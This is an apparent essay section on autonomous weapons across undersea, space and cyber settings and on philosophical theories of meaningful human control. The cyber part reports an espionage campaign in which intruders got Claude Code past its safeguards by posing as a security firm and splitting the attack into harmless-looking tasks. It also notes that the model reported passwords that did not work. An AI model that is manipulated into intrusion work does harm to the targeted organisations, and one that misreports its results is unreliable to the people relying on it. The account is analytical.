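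Outsiders also know less about these craft than about ordinary warships. States voluntarily report transfers of major arms to a United Nations register, but its warship category covers only vessels of at least 500 tonnes, or smaller ones that launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. Among uncrewed craft with a published weight, García García and colleagues found none above 500 tonnes, and most weighed 10 tonnes or less.

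### Undersea

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs ordinary radio signals, including those used for satellite navigation, within a few metres or less. Very low frequencies reach submarines at shallow depth, but they need huge transmitters and carry text only slowly. Engineers can connect a vehicle by cable, which limits where it can go, or have it surface to communicate. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* describes a craft that works underwater for days, then surfaces to send its data and receive new instructions.

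The remaining option is sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so a message needs 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. Suppose an underwater vehicle at that distance detects a possible submarine and asks its operator for permission to attack. Even if the operator replies at once, the exchange takes 40 seconds, in which time a submarine moving at 20 knots travels about 400 metres. A human in the loop is therefore possible at this range, but the operator would have very little information on which to decide, because sound carries far too little data for live video. At 300 kilometres the exchange would take more than six and a half minutes, if the signal got through at all.

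UNIDIR distinguishes whether communication with an undersea vehicle is possible from whether it is desirable, and navies may also prefer to avoid it even where it is possible. A vehicle that does not communicate is harder to find, jam or take over, but its owner cannot update the mission or check that the vehicle still works as intended. UNIDIR regards the strategic advantage of not communicating as perhaps the greatest reason for concern. A weapon could lie on the seabed for months while its government changed its objectives or ended the war. Better image recognition would not help, because the weapon's sensors could not detect a ceasefire.

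The CAPTOR mine (short for "encapsulated torpedo") is an early example of a weapon that worked this way. The United States Navy used it from 1979 to 2001. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine, which stayed anchored in deep water. If it detected a matching sound signature, it released a torpedo that homed in on the target submarine. VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of an American patrol squadron, adds that the mine could distinguish submarines from surface ships and attacked only submerged targets.

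The CAPTOR mine could attack without a person's approval, and nobody updated its stored acoustic signatures after the Navy had laid it. Planners controlled it by choosing its position and the signatures it stored. UNIDIR asks whether CAPTOR escaped controversy because it could not move far. That is probably part of the reason, since a commander at least knew where the weapon was. The setting also helped, because almost every large submerged vessel belongs to a navy and civilians were therefore unlikely to match the profile. The mine might still attack a submarine belonging to a neutral state, or to the navy that laid it, if the stored signatures were not specific enough. CAPTOR is a favourable case for control through preset conditions, and a weapon used on a road near a village would lack many of its advantages. There is no public record of CAPTOR sinking a submarine in war, so its error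 rate in combat is unknown.

A 1907 convention already requires free-floating contact mines to disable themselves within an hour. Those mines could not recognise a warship, so the convention limited how long they could drift while armed. A time limit would similarly restrict a modern undersea weapon, which could apply it without contacting anyone.

Current undersea vehicles mostly gather information or deal with mines. American forces first used autonomous underwater vehicles for mine warfare in the Iraqi harbour of Umm Qasr in 2003. García García and colleagues found that some current craft can wait for weeks or months in a low-energy mode, and that 72% of the underwater ones they reviewed operate at depths between 200 and 4,000 metres. Designers generally give underwater vehicles more autonomy than surface boats because communication underwater is poor. Australia ordered dozens of large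 Ghost Shark vehicles in 2025, and its government lists surveillance and strike among their tasks. That list does not establish whether software may choose what a Ghost Shark strikes.

North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, said on 17 October 2026 that the country had fired a "super-speed" torpedo called Zam-2.0 two days earlier, and that it used artificial intelligence for target detection and guidance. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new precision-guided torpedo using AI* (2026) thought it might be a supercavitating torpedo, which creates a bubble around its nose to reduce drag. Other countries have reportedly struggled to guide such torpedoes at high speed.

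Two South Korean analysts, neither of whom had been able to examine North Korea's AI-assisted torpedo, disagree about how dangerous it would be. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University suggested that AI might help a torpedo tell ships from decoys, according to Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system*. Yang Moo-jin, a former president of the University of North Korean Studies, pointed out that a fast torpedo is loud, which makes it easier to detect.

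*N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that North Korea tested a high-speed torpedo again on 9 November and said it would enter service in early 2027. KCNA gave no specifications this time, and the newspaper describes only the October weapon as using AI. Defence24's *North Korea’s new torpedo* adds that state media published no photographs. South Korea's Yonhap agency linked the November test to a series of more than 180 propulsion trials, the same number KCNA gave in October, so the two weapons may be the same. The tests probably took place, but the role of AI in them remains an official claim, and KCNA's wording would also fit a torpedo that only homes on a ship that a human crew had already chosen.

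### Space

Radio works very well in space. Near the Earth, gaps in contact restrict human control more than delay does. A command reaches a satellite 36,000 kilometres up in about an eighth of a second. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up crosses the sky above a ground station in about ten minutes, and may then be out of contact for an hour or more unless other satellites relay its signals.

Software already fills some of those gaps. SpaceX's Starlink satellites automatically move to avoid predicted collisions. Operators often see a close pass coming hours or days ahead, so people could make many of these decisions in time, but a fleet of thousands produces too many for them to handle. Approaching another satellite on purpose is harder, because small errors matter at a distance of a few metres. In 2005 an experimental NASA craft tried to approach an old communications satellite without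 human guidance. Its navigation went wrong, it used up its fuel and it bumped into the satellite.

In 2022, NASA's DART probe deliberately struck Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid about 11 million kilometres away. Signals took more than half a minute to travel one way, so the probe steered itself for roughly the last four hours, and its software had to distinguish the moon from the larger asteroid beside it. People had chosen that one object years before impact. DART was not a weapon, but its guidance resembled target lock with a very long delay.

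An attack on a satellite would probably also begin with a particular object. Governments and companies track satellites and publish their orbits, so a commander has little need to send a weapon to search for "a military satellite" as a class. The attack would then apply force to what Article 36 calls a "where and when", even if software handled the whole approach. It is harder to know how the satellite is used. One satellite can carry military messages and civilian television at the same time, and a picture of it would not show how much of each it carries.

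Almost nobody is physically present in space, apart from the crews of space stations, but many people on the ground depend on satellites. UNIDIR compares space with the oceans because both are vast and mostly empty, with small regions that are very crowded. Its examples in space are low orbit and geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Debris makes the crowding worse. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, as did Russia in 2021, and each test left well over a thousand trackable pieces. A controller may be able to call off an approach until shortly before contact, but has no control over the resulting fragments, which may stay in orbit for years or decades and threaten the attacker's own satellites too.

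In both tests, a government had selected its own satellite as the target. Military satellites have also moved close to those of other states. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force described several Chinese satellites making coordinated manoeuvres around one another and called it practice for "dogfighting". This is an official claim by a rival of China. Civilian trackers can follow such movements, but they cannot see whether a person or a program ordered each one. There is no public evidence that software has chosen and attacked a satellite, though outsiders might find it hard to prove if it had.

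### Cyber

In a computer network, a program can be both the vehicle and the weapon. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the clearest case of targeting conditions fixed in advance. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

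Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers but caused physical damage through very few of them. Engineers at the security company Symantec analyzed the code and found that it searched for one type of industrial controller, connected to at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers that were running at unusually high speeds. When it found this setup, it changed the drives' speeds and hid the change from the plant's staff. The designers also set the worm to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

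Stuxnet's target profile was the configuration, and the date was a mission parameter. Stuxnet hardly needed a confidence threshold, because a controller's model number either matches the stored one or does not, whereas a camera image only resembles a carrier to some degree. Designers of cyber weapons can therefore make a profile far more exact than designers of drones can. But an exact match does not show what the equipment is used for. If a laboratory in a neutral country had run the same drives in the same arrangement, Stuxnet would have attacked them too.

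The worm's designers kept some contact with it through servers from which infected computers with internet access could fetch a new version. The plant's control network was isolated from the internet, however, so people could control the sabotage itself only through instructions written beforehand. That control limited the physical damage but did much less to limit the worm's spread. Once copies had reached computers around the world, the designers could not recall them, and other people had to remove them.

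A more recent operation kept people involved throughout. In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected intruders using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

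People chose the targets. The model then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The intruders got around its safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions for each organisation targeted. People approved the move from reconnaissance to active intrusion, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take.

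These were real decisions, but they came late and took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. By the time the person approved the intrusion, the AI had already written the attack code and checked that it would work. In another example, involving a database, the AI created a secret account for later access and downloaded the results to a local system before a person approved what the group would finally take. A count of decision points therefore overstates human control if the software has already taken some of the important steps. People also needed to check the AI's reports, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

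All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and can see how people use it but not what else they did. In the same report, Anthropic argues that Claude is crucial for defending against such attacks, which is close to a sales claim. Some details, such as the invented passwords and the success of a fairly simple deception, are easier to believe because they reflect badly on Claude. The percentages are harder to interpret, because most of the work in an attack may be routine while one person chooses the target.

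Neither operation was lethal. Stuxnet broke machines, and GTG-1002 stole information. GTG-1002 falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system used here because it applied no force and people approved the main stages. Stuxnet comes much closer to meeting it, since it found and damaged its target without further approval.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but not cyber tools. In *Autonomous weapon systems and cyber operations*, UNIDIR observed that international discussions focused on conventional weapons, although armed forces also want autonomy in cyber operations. States could agree that a program that destroys equipment or kills people counts as a weapon under the CCW, but they have not. The CCW currently does not clearly cover a tool like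 Stuxnet, and it does not cover an espionage campaign like GTG-1002.

Other international law still applies to autonomous cyber systems. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, examines the rules on the use of force, self-defence, intervention and sovereignty. It finds that autonomy raises no fundamentally new legal issue under these rules but makes a violation more likely, especially when the program uses AI and its effects are hard to predict.

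### The five settings side by side

| | Air | Surface | Undersea | Space | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Link to a person** | Good unless jammed; about half a second's delay or more through a high satellite. Harpy needs no link | Good by radio or satellite unless jammed | Cable, slow sound, or radio after surfacing | Fast, with gaps for low satellites | Good over the internet; none inside an isolated network |
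| **Time alone** | Usually hours | Seconds or minutes for attack boats that lose their link; weeks for large vessels | Days to months | Minutes to hours between contacts | Hours at a time in GTG-1002; potentially years for Stuxnet |
| **Target profile** | Radar signal or image class; none if a crew picks the target | Usually none, because an operator picks the ship; otherwise a signal, echo or outline | Sound signature | Usually one object in a known orbit | Exact equipment configuration in Stuxnet; organisations named by people in GTG-1002 |
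| **Who else is present** | People on the ground, some civilian aircraft | Merchant ships, fishing boats, survivors | Neutral and friendly submarines | Civilian satellites and the people who rely on them | Anyone with a connected or infected computer |
| **Recall** | Possible while a link holds | Possible while a link holds | Only when a message gets through | Often possible before contact; impossible for debris | Possible in GTG-1002; impossible for Stuxnet's scattered copies |
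| **Demonstrated use** | Strikes by remote crews; one authorised missile test by an MQ-28 wingman | Nearly all of the 43 verified attacks took place in two busy seas; long voyages without attacks | CAPTOR in service, with no known sinking; mine warfare in 2003 | Automatic avoidance and approach; no known autonomous attack | Sabotage by Stuxnet; thefts by GTG-1002, on Anthropic's account |
| **Official claim** | People will consent to a wingman's use of weapons | Sea Hunter would track submarines for months | North Korea's AI-guided torpedo; a strike role for Ghost Shark | Chinese "dogfighting" practice, according to a US general | No state has acknowledged either operation |
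| **Sales claim** | Harpy is "fully autonomous"; Mini Harpy engages targets "of all types" | None discussed | None discussed | None discussed | Claude is crucial for cyber defence |

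## Philosophical arguments over who exercises control

In the hypothetical attack, the commander set a rectangular area, a deadline and a limit of one strike, but nobody approved the strike itself. A public dispute began in Britain in 2013 over whether setting such limits amounts to human control, and the debate's central phrase comes from that dispute.

### "Meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The next month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 note on military doctrine. In the note, the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system assessed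 the rules of war properly. The promise and the note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that a person would set some parameters for even the most autonomous weapon. It considered this plainly insufficient and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

According to the group, such control requires that the people who plan and operate an attack have information about the target area, the reason the system proposes a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects in that place. An operator must start the attack with a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A single attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if the system carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and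 its surroundings.

Article 36 acknowledged that some weapons already responded to preset conditions, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles. Defenders of these weapons usually argue that the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs. Article 36 complained that the ministry gave no guidance on how narrow these limits had to be. In a Commons debate that June, which Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces, a minister repeated the promise and added that a person always sets the parameters of any automatic mode. Article 36 had already rejected this as insufficient. In November, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked governments at what point control ceases to be meaningful.

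Others soon adopted the phrase but dropped "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that the shortened phrase could refer to control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. In the invented case, the commander controlled the drone in the sense that it did what he had told it to do, but nobody controlled the attack at 14:27.

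### The responsibility gap

Much of the philosophical worry about control is about blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias mostly discusses civilian machines, including lifts, a robot dog and a vehicle on Mars. He observes that people normally use a machine's operating manual to divide responsibility for it. The manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning while in use, because no manual can describe what they will do.

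Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war crimes and asked whether the designer, the commanding officer or the machine could bear the responsibility. Together, their arguments run as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. The designers of a machine that learns and acts by itself cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
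3. The commander and the operator cannot predict this either.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can punish it.
5. For some of the deaths such a machine causes, there is therefore nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.
6. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. An army may therefore not use weapons of this kind.

Matthias's argument stops at the fifth step, the responsibility gap. He believes that society will keep using such machines and must change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow adds the premises about punishment and just war, and concludes that deploying the weapons is wrong. In a summary of his argument quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Sparrow concedes that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but it would then sometimes hold officers entirely responsible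 for "actions over which they had no control".

The premise about designers is weaker for many real weapons than for Matthias's machines. He describes designers gradually losing control. A programmer can inspect and correct every instruction in a program written line by line, but can discover what a neural network has learned only by testing it. If the machine also learns by trial and error after delivery, its maker must allow some mistakes, because the machine cannot adapt without making them. The drone in the invented attack uses a neural network, but its profile does not change in flight, so testers can measure how often it errs on a given set of objects.

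Matthias replies that a figure such as "97% of lifts perform well" is no guarantee against an error and so does not help to settle who is responsible for one. But that would excuse too many people, because knowing the risk is often enough to make someone responsible. A gunner who fires into a crowded street cannot predict whom the shell will hit, yet few would say that he is not responsible for the deaths.

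Other critics reject different steps in the argument. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people and can do the same for autonomous weapons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. On this view, either the weapon is an agent and can be responsible, or it is not an agent and the decisions belong to people. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the premise about punishment. Its objection might matter for some future robot, but an image classifier has nothing that punishment could take away and would not be aware of being punished.

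Schulzke's reply is the most useful of these for current weapons, but it leaves a problem. An officer can answer for his soldiers partly because they understand his orders and can also answer for themselves. A drone cannot share the blame, so the people involved must divide all of it among themselves, and each may sincerely believe that most of it belongs to someone else.

### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

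Matthias borrowed his idea of control from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, used the same theory to work out how the gap might be closed.

Fischer and Ravizza say that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process behind the decision respond to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason against the action and stop. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street does not meet this condition if he knows that he ought to help but is unable to leave the house. The process must also be the person's own. Someone acting after brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but does not meet this second condition.

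The theory is compatibilist, so it holds that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes, and they may conclude that handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility. Compatibilists can ask whether a person and a machine together still respond to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act. From the requirement to respond to reasons they derive a condition called tracking, which they make more precise with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement "children are present at the target", and let M be the method, such as a drone's camera and software, that an officer uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

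- If P were false, M would not report P.
- If P were true, M would report P.

This requirement covers what a system would do in other circumstances, so a good test score is not enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, because it was not tracking the difference between the animals. A classifier that recognised carriers by the mud around them would have the same fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept software that works with probabilities, but say that someone must set a reasonable threshold for its reliability.

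The condition requires the system to track human reasons as well as facts. If the presence of children would be a reason for the officer to hold fire, a drone that detects them and fires anyway fails the condition, as does one that never detects them.

The other condition, tracing, comes from the requirement that the process be one's own. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Similarly, nobody has to be in control at the moment a weapon strikes, as long as its behaviour traces back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't predict the result, but he can't blame the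 coin afterwards because he chose to rely on it.

To avoid a responsibility gap, the same person must both understand the system and know that they are responsible for its use. For example, a drone's engineers may know its weaknesses very well but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts this responsibility but has had too little training and overestimates the drone. Nobody has lied or been lazy, but there is still a responsibility gap. The gap can therefore arise even if the machine does not learn in use, and better training or a better manual could close it.

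Operators have a duty too. Van den Hoven had earlier discussed airline pilots, who must normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. Before depending on such a system, a pilot should check that it will let him do what he ought to do, or rely on others who have checked. Designers must make that check possible. Commanders may have a lot to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would have to consider, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it will be used, the chance of switching it off in time, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators.

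On this account, current technology does not allow meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon that attacks without supervision in a changing, unstructured setting. Future weapons could be under such control if they were reliable enough and people used them only in suitable operations. Changing the setting can help as much as changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The deep water around a CAPTOR mine similarly separated civilians from a weapon that could not cope with them.

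The theory's proponents accept its uncomfortable implication that an attack can be under meaningful human control and still be a crime. Suppose a commander does not care whom a drone kills, and for that reason uses one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The drone tracks his reasons and its conduct traces back to him, so it is under meaningful human control, and he is answerable for the crime.

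### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives from them four properties that a system of people and software should have. Its examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties are easy to apply to the drone.

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations, and the software stays within it. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do to what it can do: a hammer can serve as a weapon, but it should not. For the drone, the domain might include an open valley at the front and exclude a road to a field hospital, even if the camera works equally well in both.
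2. People and software have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. By "carrier", the commander means an enemy vehicle that is taking part in the fighting. The software's "carrier" is whatever resembles the training pictures. The more the two meanings differ, the less the commander knows about what he has authorised.
3. A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. It would be unfair to blame an operator without a radio link for failing to stop an attack. It might be nearly as unfair if he had a link but only ten seconds to judge a poor picture.
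4. Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. An army could, for example, record who accepted the confidence threshold and who approved the drone's use in that valley.

The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, arrived at these four properties by discussing what would satisfy tracking and tracing. They did not run an experiment, and they have not shown that systems with all four properties cause fewer wrongful deaths. The properties are useful mainly for finding faults. For example, an investigator could use them to see fairly quickly that an army had given an operator responsibility without the power to act on it.

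### The case for the operator

The philosopher Peter Asaro insists on a human decision close in time to each attack, because only someone who can see the target during the attack can notice that a crew is surrendering or that a child has run into the road. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) quotes Asaro's conditions for the person deciding, who must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result.

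A person who is present may also find a reason that nobody wrote down. In her earlier work on what autonomous weapons can know, Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The snipers never considered her a target, though a machine built to attack combatants might have killed her lawfully. Designers could add a rule about children, but the snipers did not need anyone to have anticipated the case.

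But an operator may lack the time or knowledge to use this advantage. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that merely requiring an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose. Operators see only what the system shows them, have little time, and may follow the machine because of how it presents the information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor can hardly be effective when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. Automation bias makes this worse. Article 36 (2015), which campaigns for human control, had already told British members of parliament that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer says so.

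Defenders of the operator can reply that these faults come from how the job is set up. An army could give each operator fewer vehicles, more time and better information, and could save the operator's attention for when it is needed. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance boat that crosses empty ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when someone needs to avoid a collision.

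That answers the objection only where the operator has a communications link to the weapon and enough time to intervene. Matthias wrote that one could require a specialist to check every result from a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but the machine is meant for places without specialists. A drone built to fly through jamming, or a mine on the seabed, is likewise meant for places where an operator cannot check its decisions. The argument therefore does not establish that an operator controls such a weapon. An army gives up that control by choosing one, which is a reason to choose a different weapon near a village.

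### The case for the designer

In its working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the American delegation in Geneva used the problem of the inattentive operator to argue for automation. The delegation distinguished judgement over the use of force from control over a weapon. An operator who presses a button by reflex may control every aspect of the weapon while exercising little judgement. The delegation therefore claimed, in a Firlej and Taeihagh quotation, that people can exercise judgement through automation. Its examples include the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand.

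If people can put judgement into a weapon before the battle, much of it seems to come from designers. Their choices about the sensor, the profile and the threshold determined which object the drone struck at 14:27, while the operator only typed in numbers. Matthias's cancer machine is a good example, although he uses it to argue the opposite. Its programmers deliberately set it to favour false alarms over missed cancers, and so decided which kind of mistake patients would suffer. Designers can also build in restraint. In another of Devitt's examples, a child walks into a targeted building after launch. An ordinary missile would still hit the building, but a weapon that could detect the child and abort would prevent a death when a distant operator had no time to intervene.

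The American argument proves less than it may seem to. An operator who presses the button by reflex shows that approval is not enough for judgement, but approval may still be necessary. The delegation also did not claim that designers alone exercise the judgement, since commanders use automation to carry out their intentions. And a missile flying at a ship is an unusually easy case, because there is no one aboard whose behaviour could affect the right response.

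Designers also cannot foresee the particular attack. Matthias says that a machine's creator gives up part of his control to the environment in which it operates, and that an autonomous machine acts out of its creator's sight. Article 36 also objected to the British doctrine note for treating distinction and proportionality as hard problems that better software might solve. The group argued that these rules have no definitive solution for a tester to confirm. People must make moral judgements to apply them, and the law develops as people argue about those judgements and choose to comply. An engineer who fixes an answer in advance applies one contested reading of the rules to future battles.

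Designers can often be blamed for an event if they could foresee that kind of event. Every engineer who works on weapons knows that crews surrender, even though none could have known that a crew would climb out with their hands up near that village on that afternoon. If the software cannot detect a surrender, somebody either decided to leave that out or failed to consider it, and can be blamed for either. This makes designers answerable for foreseeable weaknesses, but it does not put them in control of the attack, any more than a brake manufacturer controls a car. They control how the weapon will err, but someone else chooses where to use it.

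### The case for the commander

Most arguments about autonomous weapons focus on the last moments before a strike. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that this focus misses most of the human decisions. She attended targeting courses and war games and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, and she describes how NATO forces choose targets in a six-phase cycle.

Before the cycle begins, the member states' governments approve broad sets of targets. The commander then turns their political aims into military objectives. Staff analyse, check, nominate and prioritise possible targets, and others work out which means would have the desired effect on each one. The commander's decision, the mission and an assessment of the results follow. Ekelhof reports an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting. People therefore "select" a target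 several times, often long before anyone launches a weapon.

On this view, an attack without an operator's approval may still involve many human decisions. Another scholar, Mark Roorda, concludes that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control if commanders follow NATO's procedures properly, because they will then use it only where it will do what they intend. Ekelhof, more cautiously, says that autonomous technology could increase human control by improving people's understanding of the situation, or lead to an unacceptable loss of control. She also quotes a warning in American air force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing".

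The procedures help most when staff use them to choose a particular target. In the invented software attack, they chose only a class of vehicle, so even careful staff could not have checked the object the drone found at 14:27, however many decisions came before launch.

Devitt (2023) proposes that a commander draw up an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system, so that decisions made beforehand are more like those made during an operation. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The commander and his advisers would first work with the system in trials and simulations. They would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds so that they could consider each step, and speed up a months-long undersea patrol to hold their attention. They could also break a swarm's behaviour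 into parts that a person can follow. The directive would then specify what the system may do, and lawyers could examine it after an incident.

Unlike typing numbers into a drone at 14:05, this gives people time for the slow reasoning that battle prevents. It might also satisfy tracing, since the commander would have seen the system fail in simulation and signed the directive anyway. But Devitt offers a method rather than a set of rules, and leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough for it. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient accepts risks to his own body, whereas a commander's directive imposes them on people in a valley who have not agreed to them.

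In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of control. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes fairly simple machines and constant supervision, and so deprives armed forces of military advantages. Their alternative builds on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. They use Australian doctrine, which divides command into responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders, so a commander who gives up detailed control remains responsible.

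Mission command works, however, because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant told to stop enemy carriers from reaching a bridge will probably leave alone a carrier driving away from it with stretchers on the roof. The drone has only a target profile and a rectangular search area, with no information about the bridge. Hepworth and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They list the principles of mission command, including trust, shared understanding and initiative, and for several of them answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet them. A "no" on shared understanding would be serious, since shared understanding is what justifies the freedom given to subordinates in human armies.

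Every account that spreads control over a long process raises a different worry. Political leaders approved the class of target, analysts supplied the profile, engineers set the threshold, a lawyer reviewed the weapon and an officer drew the rectangle, and each may hold the next responsible. Schulzke would answer that armies have always worked this way and still assign responsibility. The tracing condition is stricter. It requires at least one person both to understand the weapon and to accept responsibility for its effects. The commander who authorises the attack is the obvious candidate, but the army would only be choosing someone to punish if it did not make sure that he understood the weapon well enough.

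### A carrier with wounded on board

Suppose the object at 14:27 was the carrier the scouts had seen, but at 14:12 its crew had taken on five badly wounded soldiers and started for a field hospital. The drone's software matched the vehicle correctly, and the attack stayed within all the commander's limits. Nothing malfunctioned, and the strike killed people who could no longer fight. Whether the strike was legal might depend on whether the carrier bore a red cross and what the commander could have known, but the question of control is separate.

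An operator with a camera would not necessarily have done better. If the wounded were already inside and the hatches were shut, the operator would also have seen an ordinary carrier and might well have fired at 14:27. If the carrier's crew had been loading stretchers when the camera arrived, or had put a red cross on the roof, a person could have understood at once what that meant. In Nozick's terms, neither the operator nor the drone tracks hidden wounded, but a person who is watching tracks visible ones without special preparation. The case for the operator depends on visible signs and enough time to look for them.

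The designers could have trained the software to recognise stretchers and red crosses and to break off the attack. They could have foreseen that carriers would evacuate the wounded, so they need to justify leaving this out. Perhaps the sensors were too poor, or the enemy might have painted red crosses on every vehicle. But even if the designers had done all this, they could not have known about the closed hatches, and they did not send the drone to that road.

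Suppose a commander sent an autonomous drone that struck a personnel carrier and killed the wounded on board. He did not know that this carrier held wounded, but after a morning's fighting he could expect that some carriers would. He could have excluded the road to the hospital or sent a remotely piloted drone instead. If he knew that the software could not recognise the wounded and accepted the risk, the deaths trace back to him. If the manufacturer had told him that it could, they trace back at least partly to the manufacturer. If the engineers knew of the limit but mentioned it only in an appendix, and he assumed that a modern system would somehow notice the wounded, the case is an example of the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

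Tracking gives a less clear result. The drone did not respond to the presence of the wounded, so it failed to track that reason. But if the commander had been indifferent to the wounded, the drone would have tracked his reasons. We must therefore decide whose reasons count before we can say whether the drone was under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that this is a moral choice that their theory does not settle. For a weapon, the sensible choice would be to include the reasons in the laws of war, whatever the commander wants.

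The commander has the best claim of the three to control over the attack on the wounded, because he could weigh the drone's limits against what he knew of the valley and could have chosen another weapon. But his claim depends on how well he understood those limits, and he relies on the designers for that knowledge. He also controlled only the risk of such an attack, since nobody controlled whether the drone would strike these particular men.

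### Dignity

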